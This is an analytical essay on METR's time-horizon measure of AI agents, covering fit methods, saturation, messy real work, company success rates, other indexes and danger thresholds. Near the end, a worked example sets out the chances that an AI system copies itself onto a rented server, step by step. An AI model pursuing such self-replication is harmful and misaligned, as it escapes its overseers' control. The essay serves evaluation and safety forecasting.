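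Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption with a model of the form

logit p = α − β f(log₂ t)

in which α is a system's ability and f converts human time into difficulty. METR's standard formula makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, and required only that difficulty should never fall as tasks get longer. They also required f to be the same for all 26 systems. Barry had tried splines without beating the simpler curves, probably because he gave each system its own and so had little data for any of them.

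The shared spline is close to a straight line except between two and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so a small improvement can move a system's horizon across most of that range. Nguyen and Fithian's more complex model, which also estimates a separate difficulty for each task and allows for similarities among tasks in the same family, has the same flat section. Under that model, a system with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely than one with a four-minute horizon to succeed at tasks of any given length.

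They checked both models by hiding about a fifth of the task families at a time and predicting the results on them. Both did better on all 12 measures of accuracy than the logistic curve with a shared slope, which had beaten METR's standard method on 11 of the 12. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of two to 15 minutes, roughly those of the GPT-4 era, and some of these systems' horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals. The methods nearly agree on the strongest systems, so the work changes the estimates for earlier systems more than the latest results. Evidence of the two models' advantage was weak for any single system and clear only when all systems were pooled.

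When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each system's ability α instead of its horizon and rescaled the numbers, the points fell almost exactly on METR's published ones, closer than their own improved horizons did. METR's straight-line method uses results on tasks of every length to place a system, so a flat stretch in the middle has little effect on its position. The chart may therefore represent ability on METR's tasks well, with equal distances standing for equal gains in the odds of success, while the hours on its vertical axis are wrong for part of the range. Nguyen and Fithian think the quantity shouldn't be called a time horizon in that case.

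Even this would not satisfy Lewis, since a fixed gain in the odds on METR's tasks need not be worth the same outside them. The straight line also need not continue beyond the tasks that exist today. Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason for difficulty to keep rising at the same rate past 30 hours. If the rise levels off again, systems could pass from week-long to month-long tasks with little improvement. If it steepens, they could keep improving for a long time without moving on to longer tasks.

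### Thin data where the best systems are

The critic who found only 14 TH1 tasks between one and four hours long also complained that six of them pulled down the curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best system in early 2025. The model solved about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours, but it solved none of the six between two and four hours, and its measured horizon was 59 minutes. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, and the critic suspected that Anthropic had avoided training the model on hacking for safety reasons. If so, that decision shortened a horizon that people were reading as a measure of general ability.

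The same critic rebuilt the exponential trend using only each model's overall share of tasks solved, and concluded that the logistic curve makes the trend almost inevitable. A member of METR's staff, replying in a personal capacity, said that many other curves give the same trend, including a crude straight line he had tried. Another commenter pointed out that a model that solves one more task continues the trend only if it is released at the right time. This is correct. The fit doesn't use release dates, so METR's method could have produced a chart on which progress stopped.

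The rebuilt trend suggests that a horizon is roughly the share of tasks solved, converted into hours. If a suite's tasks are spread evenly across the doublings from one second to 30 hours, a system that solves the shortest three quarters of them will get a horizon about three quarters of the way up that scale. The conversion works only at lengths where the suite has enough tasks, and as systems improve, METR keeps needing longer ones. In February 2026 METR's progress report described even the enlarged suite, TH1.1, as nearly saturated.

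### Saturation

A test is saturated when systems solve nearly everything in it. On an ordinary benchmark, the scores then bunch near the maximum. Lee cites MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, on which the best models have scored between 88 and 93% since 2024. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores have little room to rise. A time horizon has no maximum score, so when a system solves most of the hardest tasks, the fitted curve continues past them and its confidence interval grows.

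With a slope of 0.6, the formula gives a system with a two-hour horizon about a 9% chance of completing a 30-hour task. TH1.1 therefore contains many tasks that such a system nearly always fails, and those failures constrain the fitted curve. A system with a 16-hour horizon would complete 30-hour tasks 37% of the time, so METR's results would cover the top of the curve and the start of its fall, but not the bottom. The estimated 50% point would then depend heavily on the curve's assumed shape.

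In May 2026 METR reached this point with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. It estimated that the model's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long. On the same day, METR added its notice about measurements above 16 hours. The result is good evidence that the model could often do tasks that take a skilled person a working day. It gives much less information about tasks that take a week and doesn't show that the model was unable to do them, which matters for any safety claim based on an upper limit. The two intervals alone also don't show how far the model surpassed Opus 4.6, since one lies entirely inside the other.

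Because there are so few very long tasks, a single one can substantially change the measured horizon. Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the horizon of Opus 4.6 to something like eight or 20 hours. An error in the label of one long task, or one undetected cheat, could have a similar effect.

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but the main obstacle is timing people on them. METR pays the people it times at least $50 an hour, so according to Lee a single baseline for a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, if METR could find an experienced programmer who was free for a month. In the forum discussion about METR's scaffolds, another participant estimated that the existing, incomplete baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench took several researcher-years. TH2 has longer tasks, but its human times are estimates. If researchers' estimates for month-long jobs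 are only as good as those Barry checked, one in five is wrong by more than a factor of four. Nobody has yet timed enough people on such jobs to check.

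## Checking whether the result holds in real work

Even an exact time horizon would only describe tasks like the ones in METR's suite. A system that completes half of the suite's eight-hour tasks may do much worse, or occasionally better, on a job that would take an employee eight hours. To learn how well it does on real jobs, researchers have to study work that somebody wanted done, or at least test tasks that are more like it.

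### What the suite leaves out

Kwa and colleagues named five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones, and Witkin begins his critique with them. A program scores every task, so solutions have to fit a fixed format and rarely need a value judgement. No task involves cooperating or competing with other agents. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource. A single mistake rarely ruins an attempt, partly because human baselines would have been more expensive otherwise. The environment mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it.

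METR calls its tasks much "cleaner" than real economically valuable labour. For example, a programmer asked to find out why some of a company's invoices go out late may have to ask the accounts department which invoices they mean, avoid disturbing a live database, and start again when a colleague changes the billing software halfway through. Lee adds that goals often shift while people work, and that people may not agree afterwards whether the job was done well. If the invoice job were a task in the suite, the agent would get a written specification, a private copy of the database and a fixed test for the repaired program.

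Real work favours agents in some respects. METR gives both people and agents little background, whereas a company can let an agent read its code, its notes and the history of earlier repairs. An employee can also answer the agent's questions or send back a poor first attempt. The size of the gap between METR's results and performance in real work therefore has to be measured.

Witkin also raises the possibility that models do well on the suite because they have seen some of the answers, which would not help them with a new job. About 34% of the tasks in the full HCAST collection have public solutions. He identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in TH1 and found that 11 had public solutions, while another ten had public tasks without solutions. But when Barry left out the tasks that METR had published, most models' horizons changed by no more than 10%. Barry removed a narrower group of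 tasks than the one Witkin was concerned about, so this result suggests that the effect of memorisation is limited but does not rule it out.

### Messiness

A task is messy if its goals are unclear, feedback is slow, other people are involved or mistakes have serious consequences. To measure messiness, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 factors, such as whether a task is novel, limits some resource or takes place in a changing environment. They scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on these factors, then compared models' results on the messier and tidier halves.

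Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. But they improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves of the task set, and the researchers found no sign of a plateau on the messier half.

The formula for the horizon shows how both findings can hold. If messiness lowers logit p by a fixed amount m, the formula becomes

logit p = β(log₂ h − log₂ t) − m

and the horizon on messy tasks is h divided by 2 to the power m/β. With a slope of 0.6 and a made-up penalty of 1.2, the divisor is four. A system with a two-hour horizon on tidy tasks would have a 30-minute horizon on messy ones, and when the first figure reached eight hours, the second would reach two. Both would double equally often.

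Witkin draws a different conclusion from the same data. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and since those tasks are the most realistic, he thinks there is a strong case for treating that as METR's main result. The result is less damaging than it looks. The best models of early 2025 completed about half of the whole suite, but some of the drop from 50% to 30% comes from leaving out the easiest tasks, the 66 SWAA tasks, which take seconds and received no messiness scores. The 30% figure also describes models with horizons of two hours or less, and METR has since measured one at 16 hours or more.

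A bigger problem is that METR compared tidy tasks with only slightly less tidy ones. Even in the messier half, a program scores the work and no other agent takes part, so the similar trends are weak evidence about jobs with colleagues, rivals or disputed results. Kwa and colleagues accept that progress could be meaningfully slower on the tasks that make up a software engineer's job.

They also looked at why a sample of runs failed. In 12 of 31 failures, a November 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work. OpenAI's o1 did this in only two of 32, although its failures were on harder tasks. o1 gave up too early in half of its failures, compared with about a quarter for GPT-4. Agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information they hadn't been given, both of which are common in office work.

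### When people judge the work

An automatic test can only check what its author thought to include. A code fix can pass every test and still be hard to read, duplicate existing code or break a convention the rest of the project relies on. In follow-up work, METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it assessed the whole result instead of relying on a scoring program.

In March 2026 METR looked at whether software maintainers would accept code changes that recent agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real repairs to public software. All the changes had passed the benchmark's tests, but the maintainers would not merge roughly half of them into the main version, according to the summary in METR's *Notes*.

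Halving the success rate can shorten the horizon by far more than half. A system with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 passes automatic tests on 77% of 30-minute tasks and 92% of 7.5-minute ones. If maintainers rejected half of the passing work at every length, they would accept its work on 38% and 46% of these tasks. The acceptance rate would stay below 50% at every length, so the system would have no 50% horizon. Maintainers probably reject a smaller share of small repairs than of large ones. If so, the system would still have a 50% horizon, but it could be many times shorter than the one from automatic tests.

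METR draws the narrower conclusion that a naive reading of benchmark scores may overstate how useful agents are without human feedback or more work to bring out their full abilities. Human programmers revise their code after reviewers comment on it, so a fair comparison would let agents do the same.

One of the tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026 tests judgement more directly, by having METR's researchers score evaluations that models design. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered no design useful, and that recent models were "borderline above the bar". These results seem to conflict, but both can be true if the bar was lower than the standard for an evaluation that METR would actually use, or if they refer to different groups of models. METR had rated models lower a year earlier, which suggests that they have made progress, but a borderline rating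 doesn't show that they can replace the people who design evaluations.

A time horizon is calculated from attempts marked as either success or failure, so when people grade the work, the result also depends heavily on the pass mark the evaluator chooses. For example, if graders give every report an agent writes between 60 and 80 marks out of 100, the agent always succeeds with a pass mark of 60 and never succeeds with a pass mark of 85.

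The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives agents real, paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (April 2026) still cited a failure rate above 95% on remote freelance projects, probably from the same index. Both figures predate models such as Claude Opus 5.5, so they give little idea of how well agents do on such projects now.

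### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how often agents succeed at a company's ordinary work. It reported that between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Both the success rates and the human times are estimates.

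Whether agents succeed depends on the kind of work at least as much as on its length. Between August and October, they succeeded at an estimated 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. They were good at monitoring training runs but much worse at launching them. They also needed close supervision, because work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

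In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents still failed about two thirds of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Both can be true, since an agent may complete some carefully specified three-day tasks and fail many vaguer ones that take an afternoon. But the announcement is a poor guide to how often the agents succeed.

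Success rates from a workplace also depend on which tasks people delegate. OpenAI warns that its staff may have given agents a different mix of tasks as the models improved, according to a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The same report gives success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested. Because these rates differ so much, a change in the mix can easily hide progress or create a false appearance of it.

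For example, agents might improve from 80% to 90% on routine tasks and from 20% to 40% on hard ones. If three quarters of the tasks were routine at first, the overall success rate would start at 65%. If staff then gained confidence and delegated harder tasks, until only a quarter were routine, the rate would fall to about 53%, even though the agents had improved at both kinds. Staff could also learn which tasks the agents do badly and keep those for themselves, which would raise the rate without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI's totals don't show which effect was larger.

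### Naam's 33-fold gap

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these company figures to argue that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do. He puts the 80% horizon at 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates are roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. His OpenAI figure already includes an allowance in the company's favour for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. He also says the gap is growing.

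Naam estimates his benchmark figures from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The ECI is not expressed in human time, but among the models METR has measured, the 80% horizon doubles with about every five-point gain in ECI, so a model's score can be converted into an estimated horizon. The conversion is reasonable within the range of those models, but nine hours is more than twice the longest 80% horizon in METR's chart, which Naam gives as four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. An error of five ECI points would also change the estimate by a factor of two.

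The two sets of hours may also refer to different people. METR's hours describe skilled outsiders, and Kwa and colleagues found that such outsiders took five to 18 times as long as the maintainers to make repairs to METR's own software. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, who know the code, a 16-minute task at OpenAI might take an outsider between one hour 20 minutes and nearly five hours. That would reduce the 33-fold gap to about two- to sevenfold. Naam acknowledges this difference, which he puts at up to tenfold, and replies that 33 is much more than ten. But if the ECI conversion were also too generous by a factor of two, the two errors together could account for a gap of ten- to 36-fold. The errors may be smaller than that, but the comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from messiness.

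The true gap could also be larger than Naam's estimate, because a systematic error in METR's human times might shift horizons in either direction by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler calculated.

The choice of an 80% success rate matters too. A curve through OpenAI's two success rates for each month gives a rough idea of both horizons, if the tasks in each range sit on average at its geometric middle (about two hours 50 minutes for the shorter range):

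| OpenAI's agents, rough estimate | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% figures are far below the shortest task in the data and deserve little trust on their own, although the one for October happens to match Naam's. The 50% figure for October is more reliable because it is within the two-to-four-hour range. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, so the gap at 50% is at least about sevenfold. The two models come from different companies, and the true gap may be much wider because METR's figure is a minimum. But the difference between insiders and outsiders could by itself explain a sevenfold gap.

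The gap is probably wider at 80% because agents do some kinds of work badly however short the task is. If an agent succeeded only 25% of the time on a quarter of its jobs, it would need to succeed at 98% of the others to reach 80% overall. Shortening the tasks would do little to help, and its 80% horizon would mostly reflect the kinds of work it does badly. Naam's comparison is therefore strong evidence that agents are unreliable across the range of work at an AI company, but the 33-fold figure is much weaker evidence of how far off METR's time horizons are.

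### Whether the gap is growing

For anyone worried about catastrophe, a constant gap is only mildly reassuring. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, systems would reach a given horizon in real work about three years after reaching it on the suite. At the faster rate since 2023, the delay would be less than two years. Naam concedes that exponential growth makes up for such differences, and that even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings. He therefore relies on his other claim, that agents improve more slowly at work than on benchmarks, which would make the delay grow over time.

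OpenAI's figures support him at 80%. In the rough estimates above, the 80% horizon rose by less than a third in seven months, when it would have at least tripled on benchmark trends. The evidence is less clear at 50%, where the workplace horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. On TH1.1, the doubling time is 131 days for models since 2023 and, according to METR (2026), only 89 days for models since 2024. The gap between the benchmark and workplace horizons would have widened by about a fifth between March and October at the 131-day rate, and doubled at the 89-day rate. A widening of a fifth is hard to distinguish from no change, because there are only two success rates for each month and the change in what staff delegated is unknown.

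The way AI models are trained is another reason to expect slower progress on messy work. Developers have improved their models at coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a program can check the answer. Newsroom America notes that this method is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Training could therefore keep raising scores on tasks like METR's faster than it improves judgement. METR's better rating of AI-designed evaluations is evidence against this, though the rating is not expressed in hours.

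The gap may also differ between threat models. An AI system that takes over research at an AI company has to match people who know the project's code and history, so OpenAI's hours are more relevant. An intruder in a stranger's computer network starts with little inside knowledge, much like METR's contractors. For that threat, comparing agents with insiders would make the agents look weaker than they are. However, the intruder also faces defenders and serious consequences for mistakes, and METR's suite includes neither.

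Better data could settle whether the gap is constant. A company could set aside a few hundred real jobs, chosen at random from everything its researchers do, including work they would normally keep for themselves. Random selection would keep staff from favouring jobs that suit the agents. The company would time some of its own staff and some outsiders on a sample of the jobs, and give the same jobs to each new model. The people who asked for the work would judge the results without knowing which model had produced them. METR would run the same models on its own suite, so there would be no need to convert ECI scores. The suite would need enough hard tasks to avoid saturation.

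If horizons on the real jobs and on the suite doubled equally fast over a year or two, the gap would be constant and only delay the danger. A longer doubling time on the real jobs would support Naam. The results would have to cover short tasks as well as long ones, because otherwise the 80% horizon would again depend on extrapolation. OpenAI's monthly series is the closest to such data so far. Google has published figures for only one period, which cannot show a trend, and Naam complains that Anthropic has released nothing as detailed as OpenAI's data.

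## Asking whether one number can stand for general capability

Nearly all the tasks behind METR's chart are software work, but many people read it as a measure of how capable AI systems are in general. Human time looks like a scale that could fit any kind of task, which makes this reading appealing. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed such a scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI). He called a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each one. A one-minute AGI would have to answer questions about a short passage and do simple jobs on a computer, such as blurring an image. A one-day AGI would also have to negotiate business deals and develop new apps.

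METR's horizon is an easier standard to meet than Ngo's. A system only has to reach a fixed level of performance half the time, whereas on Ngo's scale it has to do better than most experts could in the same number of hours. It also has to do so on most cognitive tasks, including a great deal of teaching, managing, negotiating and diagnosing that METR doesn't test. A software horizon of 16 hours would put a system near the 16-hour mark on Ngo's scale only if it did about as well at most other work.

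### Horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) uses nine existing benchmarks for which the researchers could estimate human times and find public scores. They ran almost no new tests. Where they had scores for single tasks, or for easy, medium and hard groups, they fitted the usual curve. Many benchmarks come with only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to find both a horizon and a slope, so there they assumed METR's average slope of about 0.6.

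Suppose that half of a benchmark's questions take people five minutes and the other half take 80 minutes. A system that scores 50% overall gets a horizon of 20 minutes, because at that horizon the formula predicts 77% on the short questions and 23% on the long ones, which average to 50%. When METR tried this shortcut on its own suite, most horizons came out within 25% of the usual method's. The shortcut is less accurate when the true slope is far from the assumed 0.6. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the slope is much steeper, and the shortcut overestimated the best models' horizons.

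Horizons for science questions, maths contests and competitive programming were similar to those for METR's own tasks, at 50 to 200 minutes or more, and doubled every two to six months. Some of the estimates of how long humans take are rough. For a 15-question American school maths contest, one of the researchers estimated how a contestant should divide the three hours among the questions, based partly on having sat the exam four times.

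Visual computer use, in which an agent operates a screen or website as an office worker would, had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. The paper introducing OSWorld, one of these benchmarks, attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. But agents did about as badly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying structure, so inaccurate clicking is probably not the whole explanation. Horizons for computer use grew about as fast as those for software and were roughly two years behind. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software, which METR assessed by a different method, grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

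A time horizon makes little sense for some kinds of work. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 minutes to an hour. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than about 17 hours. That figure is a poor measure of the model's ability to do long tasks, since a question about a long video may depend on only a few moments, and a person can skip to them. METR also tested a model on a benchmark that records how much of each video is relevant, and found no clear relationship between that amount and the model's success. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

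The researchers therefore left a benchmark out of the main comparison if, for most models, doubling the time a task takes humans multiplied the odds of failure by less than about 1.28. This is a sensible rule, but it means the similar trends come only from fields where human time predicts difficulty reasonably well. People also tend to build benchmarks for skills that AI is about to acquire. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mostly on skills that the nine benchmarks leave out.

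Agents' ability also varies a lot within one profession. At OpenAI, agents succeeded more than twice as often at monitoring training runs as at launching them, though the tasks may have differed in length.

### One system with three horizons

A system might have a 50% horizon of eight hours for software, four hours for science questions and six minutes for visual computer use. The ordinary average is about four hours, and the geometric mean is 88 minutes. Neither number describes what the system can do in all three fields.

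Ngo's word "most" doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on how tasks are divided into fields. The system manages four-hour tasks in two of the three fields, so if the fields count equally, one might place it at four hours. But if computer use is split into spreadsheets, web forms and image editing, three of the five fields have a six-minute horizon, and the system's rating drops to six minutes even though the system hasn't changed. A general ranking needs an agreed way to count tasks, which nobody has.

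A danger threshold can avoid this difficulty if it concerns a particular plan. For example, a system might try to run a copy of itself on a rented server, which would take a person six hours of software work and 20 minutes of clicking through a provider's sign-up pages. The system's horizon for science questions is irrelevant to this plan. With a slope of 0.6, the system has a 56% chance of completing the software work and a 26% chance of getting through the sign-up. If the two chances are independent, the plan has about a 15% chance of working. The sign-up is harder for the system, even though a person would finish it 18 times as fast. But if another provider accepts orders through typed commands, the system can skip the clicking, and the plan's chance of working rises to 56%.

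The threshold should therefore compare the length of the unavoidable step the system is least likely to complete with the system's horizon for that kind of step. A long software horizon alone can make the system look more dangerous than it is, and a short horizon for computer use can make it look safer than it is. If the system's horizon for computer use doubled every four months, it would reach the present software horizon in just over two years, but METR had too few fields with short horizons to say whether they usually catch up or stagnate.

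### Whether capability has equal steps

Lewis objects to the scale itself, and his argument would apply even if every field had the same horizon. Going from a test score to a claim about capability takes two inferences, one from the score to the skill being tested and another from that skill to whatever we care about. Both inferences can be imprecise and still put people in roughly the right order. If one pupil answers six maths questions out of ten and another answers four, the first is probably better at maths, but we wouldn't conclude that she is 50% better. To say how much better she is, both inferences would have to be almost exact.

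Lewis argues that time horizons don't escape the problem, even though an hour is a fixed unit, because the time people need grows enormously as tasks approach the limit of their ability. He could recall an answer from the times tables much faster than a child could work it out, but he might need weeks with textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics would finish far sooner. If human time rises exponentially with difficulty, a system whose ability grows steadily will have an exponentially growing horizon, and the exponential will come from the human times used to measure it. In METR's data, he finds that the horizon doubles with each gain of about six percentage points in the share of tasks solved.

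The choice between hours and doublings makes a great difference to what counts as a large advance:

| Step | Gain in 50% horizon | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (4 minutes) to Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) | 4 hours 49 minutes | 6.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) | 7 hours 6 minutes | 1.3 |

Measured in hours, the upgrade from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was a bigger advance than everything in the history of AI up to Opus 4.5. Lewis thinks this is absurd, though he concedes the comparison may be unfair, since the estimate for Opus 4.6 was noisy and above the trend. At an 80% success rate, the upgrade was only 40% as large as everything before it. Measured in doublings, it was about a fifth of the progress since GPT-4. That seems more reasonable, but only because it matches our impressions of the models, which the chart was supposed to improve on. Doublings aren't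 quite equal steps even on METR's own tasks, given the flat stretch Fithian found between two and 30 minutes.

If Lewis is right, we can still say that one system is more capable than another, or that a system has passed the point at which it completes half of a set of eight-hour tasks, because stretching or squeezing the scale moves the system and the threshold together. We can also say that one company's best model matches what a rival had nine months earlier. A forecast of when systems will pass a threshold needs a trend that stays regular on some scale and a threshold marked on the same scale. METR's straight line can therefore be useful for forecasting even if each doubling doesn't represent the same gain in capability.

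Claims about the speed of progress are harder to defend. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, based on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results. Suppose such an index rises from 100 to 110 in one year and to 129 in the next. The rate of progress appears to have almost doubled, but if each point above 110 represents half as much ability as each point below it, the two years brought nearly equal gains. The confidence interval accounts for statistical error but not for this possibility. METR also warned that the index measures easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement.

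A partial check uses only how the index ranks models. If other companies' models took the usual time to cross the same part of the index, that part is probably not unusually easy, and Anthropic probably did speed up. The check would have to allow for the fact that companies that are behind can often advance faster than the leaders. Naam says that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with the best models elsewhere.

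The order of models in a general ranking is not completely reliable either. A model that is excellent at coding and mediocre at biology may rank above or below one with the opposite strengths, depending on how many coding tests the ranking includes. A general ranking is useful for deciding which systems to examine first, but it can't replace a test of the skill a threat requires.

### Indexes that do without human time

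The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids timing people altogether. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, described the method behind it. Because models soon outgrow any single benchmark, the ECI joins many together with the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The logistic function σ turns the result into a share between zero and one. This is nearly the same curve as METR's. The main difference is that METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, while Epoch AI estimates every C, D and α together from the scores of about 200 models on about 50 benchmarks.

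Because ECI doesn't measure human time, Epoch AI can include any subject with a benchmark, add harder tests without paying anyone to attempt them, and score models that METR never ran. But an ECI score means nothing on its own. By convention GPT-5 scores 150, and in an earlier version of the index it scored 2.7. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model of June 2026, a score of 162.5. Nobody can picture a piece of work that corresponds to the 12.5-point difference, so it is hard to set a danger threshold in ECI before seeing what models at that level can do.

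The spacing of the scores also depends on the formula. On a logistic curve, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark is the same gain as going from 73% to 88%. On a straight line, the second gain would be about two thirds of the first. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line, cut off at the top and bottom, and it fitted their data about as well as the logistic curve. By their method, GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by perhaps twice as much as GPT-4 improved on GPT-3, although many people found the earlier jump more impressive. Lewis estimates that, in hours of time horizon, the later gain was about 30 times the earlier one.

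The ECI and time horizons have both risen over the years, and any two rising series will correlate, so it is hard to judge how well the ECI predicts a time horizon. A more useful test is whether it can predict differences between models of a similar age. By Naam's rule, five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. GPT-5.2 Pro scores about five points more than GPT-5, and Lee reports 50% horizons of three hours for GPT-5 and about six for GPT-5.2, which fits the rule. Opus 4.6 fits less well. It isn't among Epoch AI's record holders, so it probably scored no higher than GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out in the same month and scored about one point more than GPT-5.2 Pro. The rule would then give Opus 4.6 a horizon less than a fifth longer than GPT-5.2's, but METR's estimate was twice GPT-5.2's. METR's wide confidence interval could explain the mismatch, as could differences between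 the standard and Pro versions or between 50% and 80% horizons.

The ECI also has large errors. The interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 159 to 165, which by the same rule corresponds to a 2.3-fold range in the horizon. Alexander Barry has since moved the index to a Bayesian model, which combines the scores with stated prior assumptions. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

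The ECI and METR's chart both show progress speeding up in 2024, but they may share a distortion. Lewis points out that developers introduced reasoning models at that time, and evaluators introduced many new tests of reasoning. METR's suite has a similar change in the type of test, from single-step tasks to longer ones. If a task has 50 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 61% of such tasks, and one that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish 36%. Longer tasks can therefore turn a small improvement in accuracy per step into a large rise in score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration mostly on measures of programming and mathematics, and cautions that harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much.

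METR now has a second measure, called the MCI. Kinniment and colleagues describe its method in an appendix to the November 2026 update, separately from their checks on the time horizon. An index built on METR's own tests could avoid one weakness of the ECI, that most models have been run on only a minority of its benchmarks. It could also include work that people grade but nobody has timed, such as designing evaluations. It would still need a separate argument for treating its steps as equal, and it would predict danger only to the extent that its tasks resemble the threat.

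### What a horizon of months or years would mean

A one-month horizon is fairly easy to imagine, because many people have worked alone on something for a month. Few have done so for several years. On projects of that length, people usually have colleagues, learn new skills and change their plans. If ten people work on a project for a year, its length could be counted as one year or ten. One person might need more than ten years to do it all, because they would have to learn the other nine people's specialities, or less than ten, because they wouldn't have to coordinate with anyone.

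Lewis notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has extrapolated the 80% horizon to between three and 125 years. Nobody works for 125 years, so METR couldn't time one person doing a task that long. The upper figure must mean either a team's combined labour or a point on a curve that no longer corresponds to one person's work. Lewis also asks how long an average physicist would have needed to discover general relativity in 1915. Perhaps no amount of time would have been enough, since the time needed for work like that depends mostly on who is doing it.

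Splitting a project changes the abilities an AI system needs to complete it. Suppose a 2,000-hour project divides into 50 pieces of 40 hours each, and a system with a 40-hour horizon has a 50% chance of getting each piece right. If the pieces are independent and nobody checks them, the chance that all 50 are right is about one in a quadrillion. If a program can reliably spot a bad piece, and each new attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, the system needs about 100 attempts on average, and many copies can work at once. In practice, agents tend to fail the same task repeatedly, so some pieces would probably stay unfinished until someone divided them differently or found another approach.

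A 40-hour horizon can therefore be enough for some projects that would take a person a year, but not others. It depends on whether the work divides cleanly, whether anyone can check the pieces, and whether the system can plan the division and combine the results. METR deliberately leaves out tasks that people could easily split into independent parts, and, as Witkin stresses, none of its original tasks involved other agents. These choices make the horizon a cleaner measure of one agent's ability to complete a long job whose parts depend on each other, but they also exclude the work on which thousands of copies would have the greatest advantage, such as searching a large number of programs for security flaws.

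Money may be a better unit for such work. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI progress, because a dollar has a clear meaning outside the test. METR's similar measure, the "expenditure horizon", is the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The AI is better value only below that budget. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model, a task volunteers had competed on since 2024. It estimated that people spent about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, mostly on ideas that failed.

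The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed, $3,300 would pay for 22 hours of a person's work. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. These results come from one already heavily optimised project, and METR considers the human cost very uncertain. But a budget can pay for one agent or a hundred, so the measure doesn't require deciding how long the job would take one person working alone.

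## Setting a danger threshold and arguing that a system is below it

An evaluator has to estimate what time horizon a particular harm would require before using a system's horizon as evidence for or against danger. The evaluator states a threat model, breaks it into tasks, estimates how long each task would take a skilled person, and then chooses a horizon below which the harm is implausible.

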